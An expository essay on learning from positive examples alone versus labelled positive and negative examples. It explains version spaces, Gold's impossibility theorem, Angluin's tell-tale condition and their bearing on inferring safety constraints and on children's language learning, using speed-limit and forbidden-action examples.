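# Learning from Positive Examples Alone and from Positive and Negative Examples

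## Positive and negative examples, and what counts as learning

Concept learning means working out a general category from particular cases. A child hears several animals called "dog" and learns to apply the word to others. A robot watches people drive and infers how fast it may go. A case that belongs to the category is a positive example, and a case known to lie outside it is a negative example. Some learners see both kinds, while others see only positive examples. Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what a learner can work out and from how much data. Its researchers have spent nearly sixty years studying what can and cannot be learned from positive examples alone.

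Positive-only data are common because people mostly record what happened and what they wanted to happen. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) point to medicine, where hospitals record confirmed cases of a disease but may not label anybody as healthy, and to web search, where a click is a fair sign of interest but the lack of a click is ambiguous. In safety, a positive example is a permitted action or a safe demonstration, and a negative example is something that somebody has labelled forbidden or unsafe. Here too, positive examples are easier to collect, because a company can film careful drivers but can't deliberately cause crashes.

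### Concepts, hypotheses and what the data leave open

Here, a concept is a set of items. The learner looks for one particular set, the target, among a collection of candidates, the hypothesis class. In Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, the target is the set of days on which a man named Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six attributes describe each day (sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water, forecast), and a hypothesis fixes some of them and leaves the rest open, such as "sunny, with a strong wind". There are 973 distinct hypotheses of this form. There are also 96 possible days, and therefore 2^96 possible sets of days, so the class contains only a tiny fraction of them. The learner needs this restriction because, if every set of days were a candidate, it could infer nothing from an example about any other day.

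Mitchell's learner is given four days, three positive and one negative. Six of the 973 hypotheses include all three positive days and exclude the negative one. These six make up the version space, the set of hypotheses in the class that fit all the data so far. They classify many days differently. For example, a sunny, warm day with a light wind, normal humidity, warm water and a steady forecast satisfies only three of them. But a sunny, warm day with a strong wind satisfies all six, whatever the humidity, water and forecast, so the learner can call it positive as confidently as if it had found the target. The closure is the set of items that every hypothesis in the version space classifies as positive.

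With positive examples only, the definitions are short. Write S for the set of examples seen and H for the hypothesis class:

- version space of S = { h in H : S ⊆ h }
- closure of S = the intersection of all h in the version space

Ben-David and colleagues note that the target is in the version space, so the closure is contained in the target. A learner that accepts only what is in the closure therefore never accepts anything outside the target, provided that the class contains the target and every label is correct.

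### A speed limit and a forbidden action

Suppose speeds are whole numbers, and the permitted ones either run from 1 to an unknown limit k or have no limit. The hypothesis class contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all speeds. Roboticists face this problem in practice. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) gives an unknown maximum velocity as an example of a constraint, a rule on allowed states or actions that holds whatever the task.

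Suppose the learner sees the permitted speeds 30, 45 and 52. The version space now holds every limit from 52 upwards, plus "no limit". The closure is 1 to 52. The learner knows that 47 is permitted without having seen it, but can't tell whether 53 is.

Suppose instead that the rules forbid at most one action, and the learner doesn't know which, if any. With ten actions, the class has eleven hypotheses, one for each action that might be forbidden and one on which none is. After the learner has seen six permitted actions, five hypotheses remain. The closure is just those six actions, because any of the other four could still be forbidden. Each new action the learner sees rules out one more, but even after nine actions two hypotheses remain. Either the tenth action is forbidden, or it is permitted and nobody happened to use it.

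The speed learner generalizes and the action learner doesn't, entirely because of the class each one is learning. Speeds are ordered, so the speed learner can infer from one permitted speed that every slower speed is also permitted. The action learner can't infer from one permitted action that any other action is permitted.

### Why only a negative example can refute "everything is permitted"

A positive example refutes any hypothesis that excludes it. If a learner guesses that the speed limit is 50 and then sees someone lawfully drive at 52, the guess must be wrong. But the hypothesis that every speed is permitted excludes nothing, so it fits any set of positive examples, however large, and only a negative example can refute it.

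If a hypothesis contains the whole target and more, every positive example also lies inside the hypothesis. A learner that settles on such a hypothesis has overgeneralized, and further positive examples will seem to confirm it. Negative examples can correct the error, but only if they fall inside the hypothesis and outside the target. If the true speed limit is 60 and the learner guesses 70, a speeding ticket at 65 shows that the guess is too high, while a ticket at 90 is consistent with it.

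Mitchell tracks the broadest hypotheses left in the version space after each of Aldo's days. After two positive days, the broadest is still "every day". The third day is negative, and three narrower hypotheses replace it. The fourth day is positive and eliminates one of the three, which had excluded that day. The imbalance is even greater with the forbidden action, where a single negative example settles a question that nine positive examples leave open.

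Learning can be defined as compression, in which the learner keeps a few labelled examples, discards the rest, and reconstructs all the labels from the ones it kept. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that this becomes trivial when every example is positive, because the learner can keep nothing and answer "positive" every time. In their own definition, a label counts as recovered only if every hypothesis not yet ruled out agrees on it.

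Ben-David and colleagues write that positive examples "give no information about the negative region". This is true of each example taken alone, but the hypothesis class can supply the missing information. In one of their small cases, the class has just two concepts, {0, 1} and {0, 2}, so a learner who sees 1 can rule out 2. But when one concept in the class contains another, as with both the speed limits and the forbidden actions, positive examples of the smaller concept can't rule out the larger one.

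Wrong labels are also harder to catch with positive examples alone. Suppose one of the demonstrators was speeding, and the learner takes 75 as permitted when the limit is 60. This removes the target from the version space. Mitchell notes that, given enough further data, a learner discovers this kind of mistake because eventually no hypothesis fits. With speed limits, that can happen only if the data include negative examples, since "no limit" fits any set of positive ones.

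### Four things "learning" can mean

Whether a learner who has seen 30, 45 and 52 has learned the speed limit depends on what counts as learning, and researchers in this field have used at least four different criteria.

The most demanding standard of learning is to name the concept exactly, which here means answering "60" and being right. E. Mark Gold set this task in his 1967 paper on language learning, which includes the classic theorem on positive data. Gold's learner may change its answer a finite number of times before it settles on one, and it need not detect that it has settled.

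Learning can also mean reaching an approximation. Items turn up according to some probability distribution, and the learner may be wrong about those that rarely appear. This approach is called PAC learning ("probably approximately correct") and is usually traced to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). In Valiant's example, a robot that has found a way to recognize elephants can teach the rule to other robots by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears, provided the rule has a suitable logical form. Teacher and pupils need to agree on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs, but it doesn't matter what they would do with unnatural ones.

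That standard is sensible for elephants but looser than it sounds for safety. If one in a million of the actions that occur is forbidden, the rule "everything is permitted" is wrong only one time in a million.

A learner might instead only have to produce new valid items. A driver who has seen one example of a legal speed, 52, can drive at 47 or 31 without learning the speed limit. Generative models are in roughly this position. Hanneke and colleagues observe that these models typically train on valid text and that their users want more of it.

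Judging items that somebody else has produced is different, because the judge can't choose them. If someone asks the same driver whether 55 is allowed, the closure doesn't provide an answer, so the driver has to guess or admit to not knowing.

A learner that has named the concept exactly can also do all the rest, if we ignore computing time. The reverse is not true, as the example of the driver shows. A claim that some system "has learned what is safe" could mean any of these things, and the evidence needed to support it depends on which one is meant.

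### Two kinds of error, and the trouble with non-elephants

A hypothesis can count something unsafe as safe, which is a false positive, or something safe as unsafe, which is a false negative. If the true limit is 60, a guess of 70 gives false positives from 61 to 70, and a guess of 52 gives false negatives from 53 to 60.

Hanneke and colleagues note that in many applications false positives are far more serious than false negatives, so a conservative hypothesis is preferable. On the road, a false negative delays a driver by a few minutes, while a false positive may kill someone. Positive examples are also worse at correcting the more serious error. A false negative tends to come to light because the learner eventually sees somebody lawfully driving at 55, but no positive example can directly expose a false positive.

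These are reasons for caution, but a learner can be too cautious. It is easy to build a learner that makes no false positives by permitting nothing, and nearly as easy to build one that permits only what it has already seen. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a review of methods for inferring constraints from expert behaviour, calls forbidding every state that the demonstrations don't cover a trivial solution. Peng and Billard's method has a threshold that controls how far a state must lie from the demonstrations to count as reliably forbidden, and at zero the method rules out nearly everything that no demonstrator visited. A car trained this way on demonstrations without hard braking would never brake hard, and here the false negative is the dangerous error. False positives do more harm than false negatives in typical cases,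 but not in every case.

Under Valiant's definition, the learned rule must never accept a negative case, but it may reject a small fraction of the positive ones. Allowing a small fraction of false positives too would require specifying what they are a fraction of, and Valiant notes that this more general version needs a probability distribution over the negative cases as well. Elephants have a natural distribution, since some kinds turn up more often than others, but it is unclear how often different kinds of non-elephant turn up.

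In another paper of the same year, *Deductive Learning*, Valiant wrote that "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". Ben-David and colleagues quote the line as an early motive for studying positive examples alone, although they score their learner on a distribution that includes negative cases, which it never sees. Hanneke and colleagues add that text has no canonical distribution over invalid outputs. Unsafe actions seem to pose a similar problem, since how often careful people commit them is weak evidence of how often a new system would.

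### When "positive" means unsafe

Readers coming from this theory to the literature on learning constraints need to know which set a paper takes as the concept, because that determines whether a safe demonstration is a positive or a negative example. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) try to recover the unsafe set. They divide the space into cells and code unsafe cells as 1 and safe cells as 0, so a safe demonstration is a negative example of the concept. Peng and Billard treat demonstrations as positive data, even though their "constraint set" is also the set of forbidden state-action combinations.

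A single paper can use both conventions. Liu and colleagues describe the constraint set as the unsafe set and, in the same section, describe a feasibility function whose high values indicate safety. In Subramanian and colleagues' *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), feasibility is 1 when a trajectory satisfies every constraint, and for a single hard constraint the cost is 1 minus feasibility.

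The mathematics does not depend on which examples are called positive and which are called negative. Valiant shows that rules made of an "and" of short "or" clauses are learnable from positive examples alone, and observes that rules made of an "or" of short "and" clauses are therefore learnable from negative examples alone. Similarly, a theorem about learning the safe set from positive examples also applies to learning the unsafe set from negative examples, provided each hypothesis is replaced by its complement.

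A reader can badly misread a guarantee about the unsafe set by forgetting to flip it to see what it implies about the safe set. Chou and colleagues show that their method can recover a guaranteed subset of the unsafe set. This is less cautious than it sounds, because the subset may leave out some unsafe behavior. Suppose the true speed limit is 60 and a learner has identified only speeds above 80 as forbidden. Those speeds are a correct subset of the unsafe set, but if the learner treats all other speeds as safe, it will allow driving at 75.

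## Gold's theorem on learning from positive data

Examples of permitted speeds can't rule out the hypothesis that there is no limit, but a learner might still reach the right answer by revising its guess as it sees more examples. Gold proved that for many hypothesis classes, even an endless supply of positive examples would not be enough.

### Texts, informants and running guesses

Gold was thinking of languages, but he defined a language broadly, as a set of strings. A set of permitted speeds is a language in this sense.

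A teacher picks a target from a class that the learner knows, then reveals items one at a time, forever, as either a text or an informant. A text lists the members of the target in any order, with any repetitions, as long as every member appears at least once. An informant lists every item and labels it as inside or outside the target.

After each item, the learner guesses a hypothesis. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are the same and correct. To identify a class, it must do this on every text for every target in the class.

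Shafer's lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021) give a sample game with whole numbers. The teacher reveals 6, and the learner guesses {6}. The teacher reveals 18, and the learner switches to the multiples of 6. The next number, 60, fits this guess, but 14 doesn't, so the learner switches to the even numbers. It keeps that guess after seeing 1002. If the target is the even numbers, the learner has succeeded, but nobody tells it so, and for all it knows the next number will be odd. Shafer compares this to science, where scientists never get confirmation that a theory is right and only stop meeting observations that force them to change it.

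Some classes are easy to learn this way. If the target must be finite, the learner can guess the set of items it has seen so far. Eventually every member will have appeared, and from then on the guess is right.

If exactly one action is forbidden, a learner can also learn which one it is, even if there are infinitely many actions. The learner numbers the actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and always guesses that the forbidden one is the lowest number not yet seen. If action 7 is forbidden, actions 1 to 6 will all eventually appear, and from then on the learner will always guess 7.

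### The theorem and its proof

According to Gold's theorem, no learner can identify from text a superfinite class, which is one that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. The regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize, form such a class. In Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the main result about text is that the class of regular languages cannot be identified from it.

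The speed-limit class is much smaller than a superfinite class, since it contains {1, 2, 3} but not {3, 17}, but the same proof works for it. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that a class is unlearnable from text if it contains an endless chain of growing sets together with their union. Speed limits form such a chain, with "no limit" as the union. Every superfinite class contains one too. If we list the members of its infinite language, the chain consists of the set of the first member, the set of the first two, the set of the first three and so on.

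Now take any learner. An adversary can build a text that defeats it:

1. Show speed 1 again and again until the learner guesses "the limit is 1".
2. Show 1 and 2 in turn until the learner guesses "the limit is 2".
3. Continue in the same way. Cycle through the speeds from 1 to k until the learner guesses "the limit is k", then add k + 1.

If at some stage the learner never guesses "the limit is k", the adversary keeps cycling through 1 to k forever. The resulting sequence is a valid text for a limit of k, so the learner has failed on a valid text.

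Suppose instead that the learner makes the expected guess at every stage. Then every speed eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for "no limit". But the learner guesses 1, then 2, then 3, and so on forever, so it never settles on a guess and fails to learn "no limit".

Johnson points out that the adversary's apparent need to read the learner's mind is only a way of speaking. A learner is a fixed rule that turns a finite sequence of examples into a guess, so the sequence that defeats it exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

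Every strategy fails in one of two ways, which Scholz (2004) illustrates with two imaginary learners in *Gold’s theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*. Cautious Connie never guesses an infinite language while a finite one fits. After seeing 30, 45 and 52, she guesses that the limit is 52. This works if there is a limit, but if there is none, she keeps raising her guess forever. Bold Bonnie is willing to guess that there is no limit. If she does so when the limit is 60, no text can show her that she is wrong.

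The same failure occurs even when the class contains only infinite sets. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves this for sequences of evenly spaced integers, some with a starting point and some infinite in both directions. For example, the adversary shows a longer and longer run of integers upwards from −1 until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", and then reveals −2. The learner fails in the same way in the forbidden-action example once the class includes "nothing is forbidden". The adversary withholds one action until the learner guesses that it is the forbidden one, then reveals it and withholds the lowest-numbered action still unseen.

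### How an informant removes the difficulty

With an informant, speed limits become easy to learn. The learner guesses "no limit" until it sees a forbidden speed, and from then on it guesses one less than the lowest forbidden speed so far. Suppose the limit is 60. If the first forbidden speed to appear is 90, the learner guesses 89, and if the next is 65, it guesses 64. Since an informant lists every speed, 61 must eventually appear, and the guess then stays at 60. If there is no limit, the learner never sees a forbidden speed, so it keeps its correct first guess.

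The argument extends to every countable class, meaning any class whose members can be listed as L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The learner always guesses the first hypothesis on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong hypothesis before the target differs from it on at least one item. The informant eventually presents that item with its label, which permanently rules out the hypothesis. Only finitely many hypotheses come before the target, so the learner reaches the target after finitely many steps and stays there. Gold called this method identification by enumeration.

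With a text, the same method fails because no example rules out a wrong hypothesis that contains the whole target. Reordering the list doesn't help with speed limits, because wherever "no limit" appears, infinitely many limits come after it. If one of those is the true limit, the learner gets stuck at "no limit" or at some limit that is too high.

Enumeration also assumes that the learner can check whether a given item belongs to a given hypothesis. Gold required his learners to be computable, so there are classes of languages they cannot learn even from an informant. Johnson reports that an informant suffices for the primitive recursive languages, where a program with loops of preset length can decide membership, but not for the class of all languages that some program can decide, because no program can list a correct decision procedure for every one of them. Gold did show that the very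 large family of context-sensitive languages is learnable from an informant.

### What the impossibility depends on

The theorem depends on the teacher being free to present examples in the worst possible order. If a simple enough program must generate the text, the sequence of examples, then their order carries information. Johnson calls it an anomaly in Gold's results that every language a program can list becomes identifiable when the text is primitive recursive and the learner may answer with a program that lists the language. The learner can search for the program that generates the text, since each new example rules out every program that would have produced a different one at that position. Drawing examples at random from a fixed distribution also limits the teacher.

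The learner must also identify the rule exactly. The problem is different if it only has to be approximately right, or only has to produce new valid items, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove possible for every countable list of infinite languages. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies a smaller relaxation, in which the learner can give several guesses at once. Two are enough for speed limits. The learner can guess "no limit" and the highest speed seen so far, and one of the two will eventually be right and stay right, but the learner still can't tell from the pair whether 90 is allowed.

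Learnability depends just as much on the class of hypotheses. If "no limit" is removed from the class, a learner that guesses the highest speed seen will succeed on every text. Any finite class is also learnable, and Angluin's later condition specifies exactly which infinite classes are. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that even with two hypotheses, no fixed number of examples guarantees that the learner has found the right one. If the only hypotheses are a limit of 60 and no limit, the learner should guess 60 until it sees a higher speed, and the adversary can withhold higher speeds for arbitrarily long.

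Finally, the learner gets no feedback. If somebody told it whether each guess was right, it could work down a list of hypotheses until it reached a correct one. If it could ask whether any given number, such as 61, is permitted, it could build its own informant.

### The argument about children

Gold's theorem interested linguists and psychologists because children seem to learn from something close to a text. MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, uses the example of a child who has worked out that past tenses end in "-ed" and so says "goed". Hearing "went" doesn't prove that "goed" is wrong, yet children who make such errors do stop making them.

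Johnson reconstructs the argument from Gold's theorem to innate knowledge. A child with no constraints on the languages it considers would face a class that is unlearnable from text. Yet children learn their languages without negative examples. So there must be constraints, and they must be innate, since children need them early and they look complicated.

Pinker (2004), in *Clarifying the logical problem of language acquisition*, writes that Noam Chomsky never appealed to Gold's theorems, though people often attribute this reasoning to him, and that Martin Braine, a firm opponent of innate grammar, was the first to notice that children lack negative evidence. *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024) does cite Gold, for the claim that only trivial finite grammars are learnable from positive evidence. That claim is too strong, because the class of hypotheses that forbid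 exactly one of infinitely many actions is learnable from text, even though every hypothesis in it is an infinite set.

Critics of the argument have also made mistakes, and Johnson collects several. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributed unlearnability to the complexity of grammar, but the proof depends on how the languages in a class overlap, not on how complex each one is. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues wrote of features that make a single language unlearnable, but any single language can be learned by a learner that always guesses it. The philosopher Fiona Cowie objected that children don't test every possible grammar and suggested that a general bias, such as a preference for certain kinds of hypothesis, would solve the problem. But the proof applies to every learner, whatever its biases or memory, so a bias helps only if it narrows the class or the texts.

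Another proposal is that children treat absence as evidence. If a child expects "goed" and never hears it, the failed prediction could count against that form. Johnson accepts that this might explain how real children recover from errors, but the theorem still applies because it covers learners that use absences. Scholz adds that most absences mean nothing. A child who has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause shouldn't conclude that grammar forbids it. Similarly, Pinker notes that children who have never heard "wugged" produce it without hesitation when given the verb "wug".

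Researchers also dispute whether children get real negative examples. MacWhinney repeats a well-known exchange in which a child says "Nobody don't like me" and the mother supplies the correct sentence. After eight rounds of this, the child says, "Oh! Nobody don't likes me." Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, considered subtler signals, such as parents responding differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably sure from such signals that it was ungrammatical. He also found no kind of feedback that all children receive at all ages for all types of error.

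Whether parents provide negative evidence remains an open question. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) contrasts Marcus with Chouinard and Clark, who argued in 2003 that parents do provide it. de Carvalho and Dautriche (2025), in *20-month-olds can use negative evidence while learning word meanings*, report that very young children can use such evidence when they get it, though this finding concerns word meanings, not grammar.

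Scholz objects that no parent comes close to being an informant, who would have to cover every non-sentence. This objection applies to Gold's positive result, but a learner may need much less negative evidence. For example, when someone is learning a speed limit, a single example of a forbidden speed reduces an infinite class of possible limits to a finite one.

Johnson's main criticism, which would hold even if children never heard a correction, is that Gold and psychologists mean different things by "learnable." Gold's learner has no deadline, but it must cope with every text, including one that repeats a single sentence for a century. A child acquires a language within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences on one estimate, needs to manage only in normal surroundings, and may end up with a language that differs slightly from its parents'. So the fact that children acquire languages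 doesn't show that those languages are identifiable in Gold's sense, and the argument for innateness depends on that inference. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, a result that has not concerned calculator makers.

This criticism seems right, and language models make it more concrete. They learn to write grammatical text from positive examples, as *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* notes, and nobody trains them on the sequence of examples that would make them fail. *One model for the learning of language* describes a program that searches a very broad class of computations and still learns grammatical systems from fairly little positive data. Neither contradicts Gold's theorem, because neither has to identify every language in its class from every possible sequence of examples.

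Neither learns without constraints. Pinker argues that any learner must favour some generalizations over others, since infinitely many fit any finite sample. He writes that a neural network's constraints lie in the features that define its units and in how the units are connected.

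## Tell-tale sets: which classes can be identified from positive data

Gold's adversary can defeat any learner of speed limits, but a learner can still find the one forbidden action among infinitely many. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin found a property that a class has exactly when a learner can identify it from a text.

### Angluin's condition

A class satisfies the condition if every concept L in it has a finite subset T such that no concept in the class contains T and is strictly smaller than L. The set T is a tell-tale set for L. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, give an equivalent form, which must hold for every concept L′ in the class:

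- if T ⊆ L′ ⊆ L, then L′ = L

Once every member of T has appeared, a learner can guess L without risk of getting stuck on a wrong guess. The target may be another concept that contains T, but if it has any member outside L, that member will eventually appear in the text and refute the guess. The error could go undetected only if the target were a proper subset of L, and the condition guarantees that no such target contains T.

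Every finite class satisfies the tell-tale condition. For each concept in the class that is a proper subset of L, we can pick one member of L that the concept lacks, and the items we pick form a tell-tale for L. For example, if the only hypotheses are a limit of 60 and no limit, {61} is a tell-tale for "no limit". An infinite class may contain infinitely many proper subsets of L, and a finite set can rule them all out only if at least one of its members rules out infinitely many.

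### Why the condition is enough

Suppose the learner has a list of hypotheses L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, with a tell-tale for each. After every example, it guesses the first hypothesis on the list that passes two tests:

1. The hypothesis contains every example seen so far.
2. Every member of its tell-tale has already appeared.

If no hypothesis passes, the learner may output any hypothesis. If the learner used only the first test, it would be performing Gold's identification by enumeration, which can get stuck on a hypothesis that is too broad.

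To see why the second test solves this, suppose the target first appears on the list as L₅. Its tell-tale is finite, so all of it eventually appears among the examples, and from then on L₅ passes both tests. Now take an earlier hypothesis, say L₂. If L₂ lacks some member of the target, that member eventually appears among the examples, and L₂ fails the first test from then on. Otherwise L₂ contains the whole target and more. By Angluin's condition, the target then can't contain all of L₂'s tell-tale, so L₂ never passes the second test. The same argument applies to L₁, L₃ and L₄. After finitely many examples, the learner guesses L₅ and never changes its guess.

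### Why a learner can't do without it

Suppose some concept L in the class has no tell-tale. Then for any finite set of examples from L, the class has a strictly smaller concept that contains them all. This is all that an adversary needs in order to extend Gold's proof to the whole class:

1. Pick a strictly smaller concept that contains everything shown so far, and list its members until the learner guesses it.
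2. Show the first member of L that hasn't appeared yet, then go back to step 1.

As in Gold's proof, if at some stage the learner never guesses the smaller concept, it fails on that concept. If it guesses the smaller concept at every stage, it fails on L, because step 2 ensures that every member of L appears.

A second proof extracts the tell-tale from a successful learner. Blum and Blum showed that if a learner identifies L, there is a finite sequence of members of L after which no further member of L will change its guess. Otherwise, an adversary could present all of L in an order that kept changing the learner's guess. The items in that sequence form a tell-tale. If a strictly smaller concept contained them all, a text for that concept could begin with the same sequence, and the learner would keep guessing L and fail to identify the smaller concept.

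### What a program needs

So far the learner could be any rule that turns examples into guesses, whether or not a computer could follow it. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) explains that, for such learners, a class is identifiable exactly when every concept in it has a finite tell-tale. A program has to find the tell-tales before it can check for them, and they can exist without any general procedure for finding them.

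Angluin considered classes in which a program can decide whether any given item belongs to any given hypothesis. She proved that a program can identify such a class from text if and only if some procedure, given the number of a hypothesis, lists the members of a tell-tale for it. There may be no way to tell when the list is complete. After each example, the learner runs the procedure longer and checks whether the examples include every member listed so far. It may guess too broad a hypothesis because a member that is missing from the examples has not yet been listed. But the tell-tale is finite, so the procedure eventually lists all of it, and the learner then withdraws its guess until the missing member appears among the examples.

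The second proof above shows why the procedure must exist whenever a program succeeds. The procedure starts with a short sequence of members of L and searches for further members that would change the program's guess. Whenever it finds some, it adds them to the sequence and searches again. Since the program identifies L, the sequence eventually stops growing, and its members are a tell-tale. Nobody can be sure that it has stopped, which is why the list in Angluin's theorem has no end marker.

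In some classes, every concept has a tell-tale but no procedure lists the tell-tales. Lange and colleagues report that a program can still learn these classes in a weaker sense. After some point all its guesses describe the target correctly, but it may switch forever between different descriptions of the same set because it can't always recognize that they are equivalent.

### Four classes

The first class consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The set {6} is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. The only sets in the class that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and each of these contains every multiple of 6, so none is a proper subset of the multiples of 6. In general, {i} is a tell-tale for the multiples of i.

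A learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples. If the target is the multiples of 6 and the text begins 60, 84, 18, the greatest common divisor goes from 60 to 12 to 6. It can fall no further, because every later example is also a multiple of 6. The learner reached the answer without seeing 6 itself, and {12, 18} would serve equally well as a tell-tale. The first example also limits how often the learner can change its guess. Each change removes at least one prime factor, and 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 has four, so the guess can change at most four times.

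The second class is the speed limits. Each finite limit k has the tell-tale {k}, since no lower limit permits k. "No limit" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of speeds has a highest member m, and the hypothesis "the limit is m" contains the whole set but is a proper subset of "no limit".

A class can be learnable even if one of its hypotheses contains all the others. The multiples of 1 are all the whole numbers, so they contain every other set of multiples, but the single example 1 rules out every smaller hypothesis. Speed limits are unlearnable because no finite set of permitted speeds does the same for "everything is permitted", since infinitely many limits lie above the highest speed in the set. If cars couldn't go faster than 300, the class would be finite and {300} would be a tell-tale for "everything is permitted", although the learner would have to see somebody lawfully drive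 at 300 before it could use the tell-tale.

In the third class, exactly one of infinitely many actions is forbidden. No hypothesis in this class contains another, so any single permitted action is a tell-tale for any hypothesis that includes it. A learner can always guess that the lowest-numbered unseen action is the forbidden one. If action 7 is forbidden and the text begins 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6, 8, this learner guesses 1, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 7 and never changes its guess again.

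Identification in the limit does little to prevent errors before the learner converges. Each hypothesis in this class forbids only one action, so whenever the learner guesses wrong, it makes the dangerous error of treating action 7 as permitted.

The fourth class adds the hypothesis that nothing is forbidden. This hypothesis has no tell-tale, because any finite set of actions leaves out some action j, and "only j is forbidden" contains that set and is a proper subset of "nothing is forbidden". Adding this one hypothesis makes an identifiable class unidentifiable. Without it, the learner knows that some action is forbidden, and that knowledge is enough to replace all the negative examples, even if the learner doesn't know which action it is. With ten actions instead of infinitely many, "nothing is forbidden" would have a tell-tale consisting of all ten.

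The learner in the third class relies on single sightings, which is a problem when the examples are private. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, require that replacing any one example barely change the probabilities of the learner's outputs. They prove that no such learner can identify a class containing two concepts that share infinitely many members if one of them has only finitely many members that the other lacks. "Only 7 is forbidden" and "only 8 is forbidden" are such a pair. A text may show action 8 just once, and a private learner can't rely on that one sighting to choose between them. If the examples are instead independent random draws from a fixed distribution that covers the target, the distinguishing examples recur, and private identification is possible exactly when Angluin's condition holds.

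### Finite thickness and pattern languages

Tell-tales can be hard to find directly, so researchers often look for a simpler property that guarantees them. Angluin's best-known such property is finite thickness, which means that each item belongs to only finitely many concepts in the class. The class of sets of multiples has this property. For example, 60 has twelve divisors, so it belongs to only twelve of the sets, and a learner that has seen 60 has only those twelve left to consider.

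Finite thickness is sufficient but not necessary. In the third class above, every action is permitted under all but one of infinitely many hypotheses, yet the class is identifiable.

Angluin's pattern languages are the standard example of a rich class with this property. A pattern is a string of fixed letters and variables, such as *axbx*, where *a* and *b* are letters and *x* is a variable. The language of *axbx* contains every string made by replacing both occurrences of *x* with the same non-empty string. Replacing *x* with *a* gives *aaba*, and replacing it with *ba* gives *ababba*. Since a replacement can't be empty, no string in a pattern's language is shorter than the pattern. A learner that has seen *aaba* therefore needs to consider only patterns with at most four symbols, and there are finitely many of those, ignoring differences in variable names.

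This argument fails if replacements may be empty, because a long pattern can then produce a short string. Whether the resulting class was learnable remained open for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it is not learnable for some alphabet sizes. Researchers are still working out which restrictions restore learnability. *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) examines patterns in which certain variables must have replacements of equal length.

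If a class has finite thickness, the class of all unions of up to k of its concepts is also identifiable from text, for any fixed k. This follows from a theorem by Wright that Lange and colleagues report. One of their examples can be restated in terms of rules about actions. Suppose a rule permits either exactly one action or every action. Each action then belongs to just two concepts, so the class has finite thickness. Unions of up to five concepts give the rules that permit at most five actions, together with "everything is permitted". Any six actions are a tell-tale for "everything", because no other rule permits six. But if a rule may permit any finite number of actions or all of them, "everything" has no tell-tale, and by Gold's theorem the class is not identifiable from text.

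Bounding the number of rules has a similar effect in much richer classes. In *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful*, Shinohara considered a restricted kind of logic program that can define any context-sensitive language. The class of all these languages is not identifiable from text, but Shinohara proved that the languages defined by programs with at most n rules (axioms) form an identifiable class for any fixed n. So every context-sensitive language belongs to some class that can be learned from positive examples, but the learner has to know the bound in advance and can't determine from positive examples whether it is right.

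### Several guesses at once

A learner that may give two guesses can handle speed limits. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, from November 2025, determines exactly when a list of k guesses is enough. For k = 2, each concept L needs a finite subset T such that every concept that contains T and is a proper subset of L has an ordinary tell-tale. Each further guess allows this condition to be nested one level deeper.

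The paper also proves that k guesses suffice exactly when the class can be split into k classes, each identifiable with a single guess. The fourth class above splits into "nothing is forbidden" and all the rest. So two identifiable classes can have an unidentifiable union, unlike in PAC learning, where the union of two learnable classes is always learnable.

If up to two actions may be forbidden, the learner needs three guesses: no action is forbidden, the lowest unseen action is, or the two lowest unseen actions are. At any moment the adversary has shown only finitely many actions, so it can continue as if zero, one or two of the unseen ones were forbidden. Two guesses can't cover all three possibilities, so the adversary can keep switching to one the learner has left out. In general, up to k forbidden actions require k + 1 guesses, and if any finite number may be forbidden, no fixed number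 of guesses is enough.

A list of possible rules is less useful than a single rule for deciding how to act, but a cautious learner can accept only what every rule on the list permits. Once the list always includes the target, everything the learner accepts is permitted. This caution restricts the learner very little when at most one action is forbidden, since it avoids only one action at any time, but much more with speed limits, since it never exceeds the highest speed it has seen.

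### Examples that come with a trace

Another way around the impossibility is to give the learner more information with each positive example. In *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) pair each example with a record of the steps a machine took to accept it. With perfect records, the learner can identify in the limit every language whose membership a computer can decide. They also work out how much error the learner can tolerate when the records are partial and corrupted by an adversary.

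A trace, or full record of a program's computation, can help a learner. Suppose a program checks each speed by comparing it with a stored limit of 60. The trace of the program approving 30 would include that comparison, so one positive example with its trace would reveal the limit.

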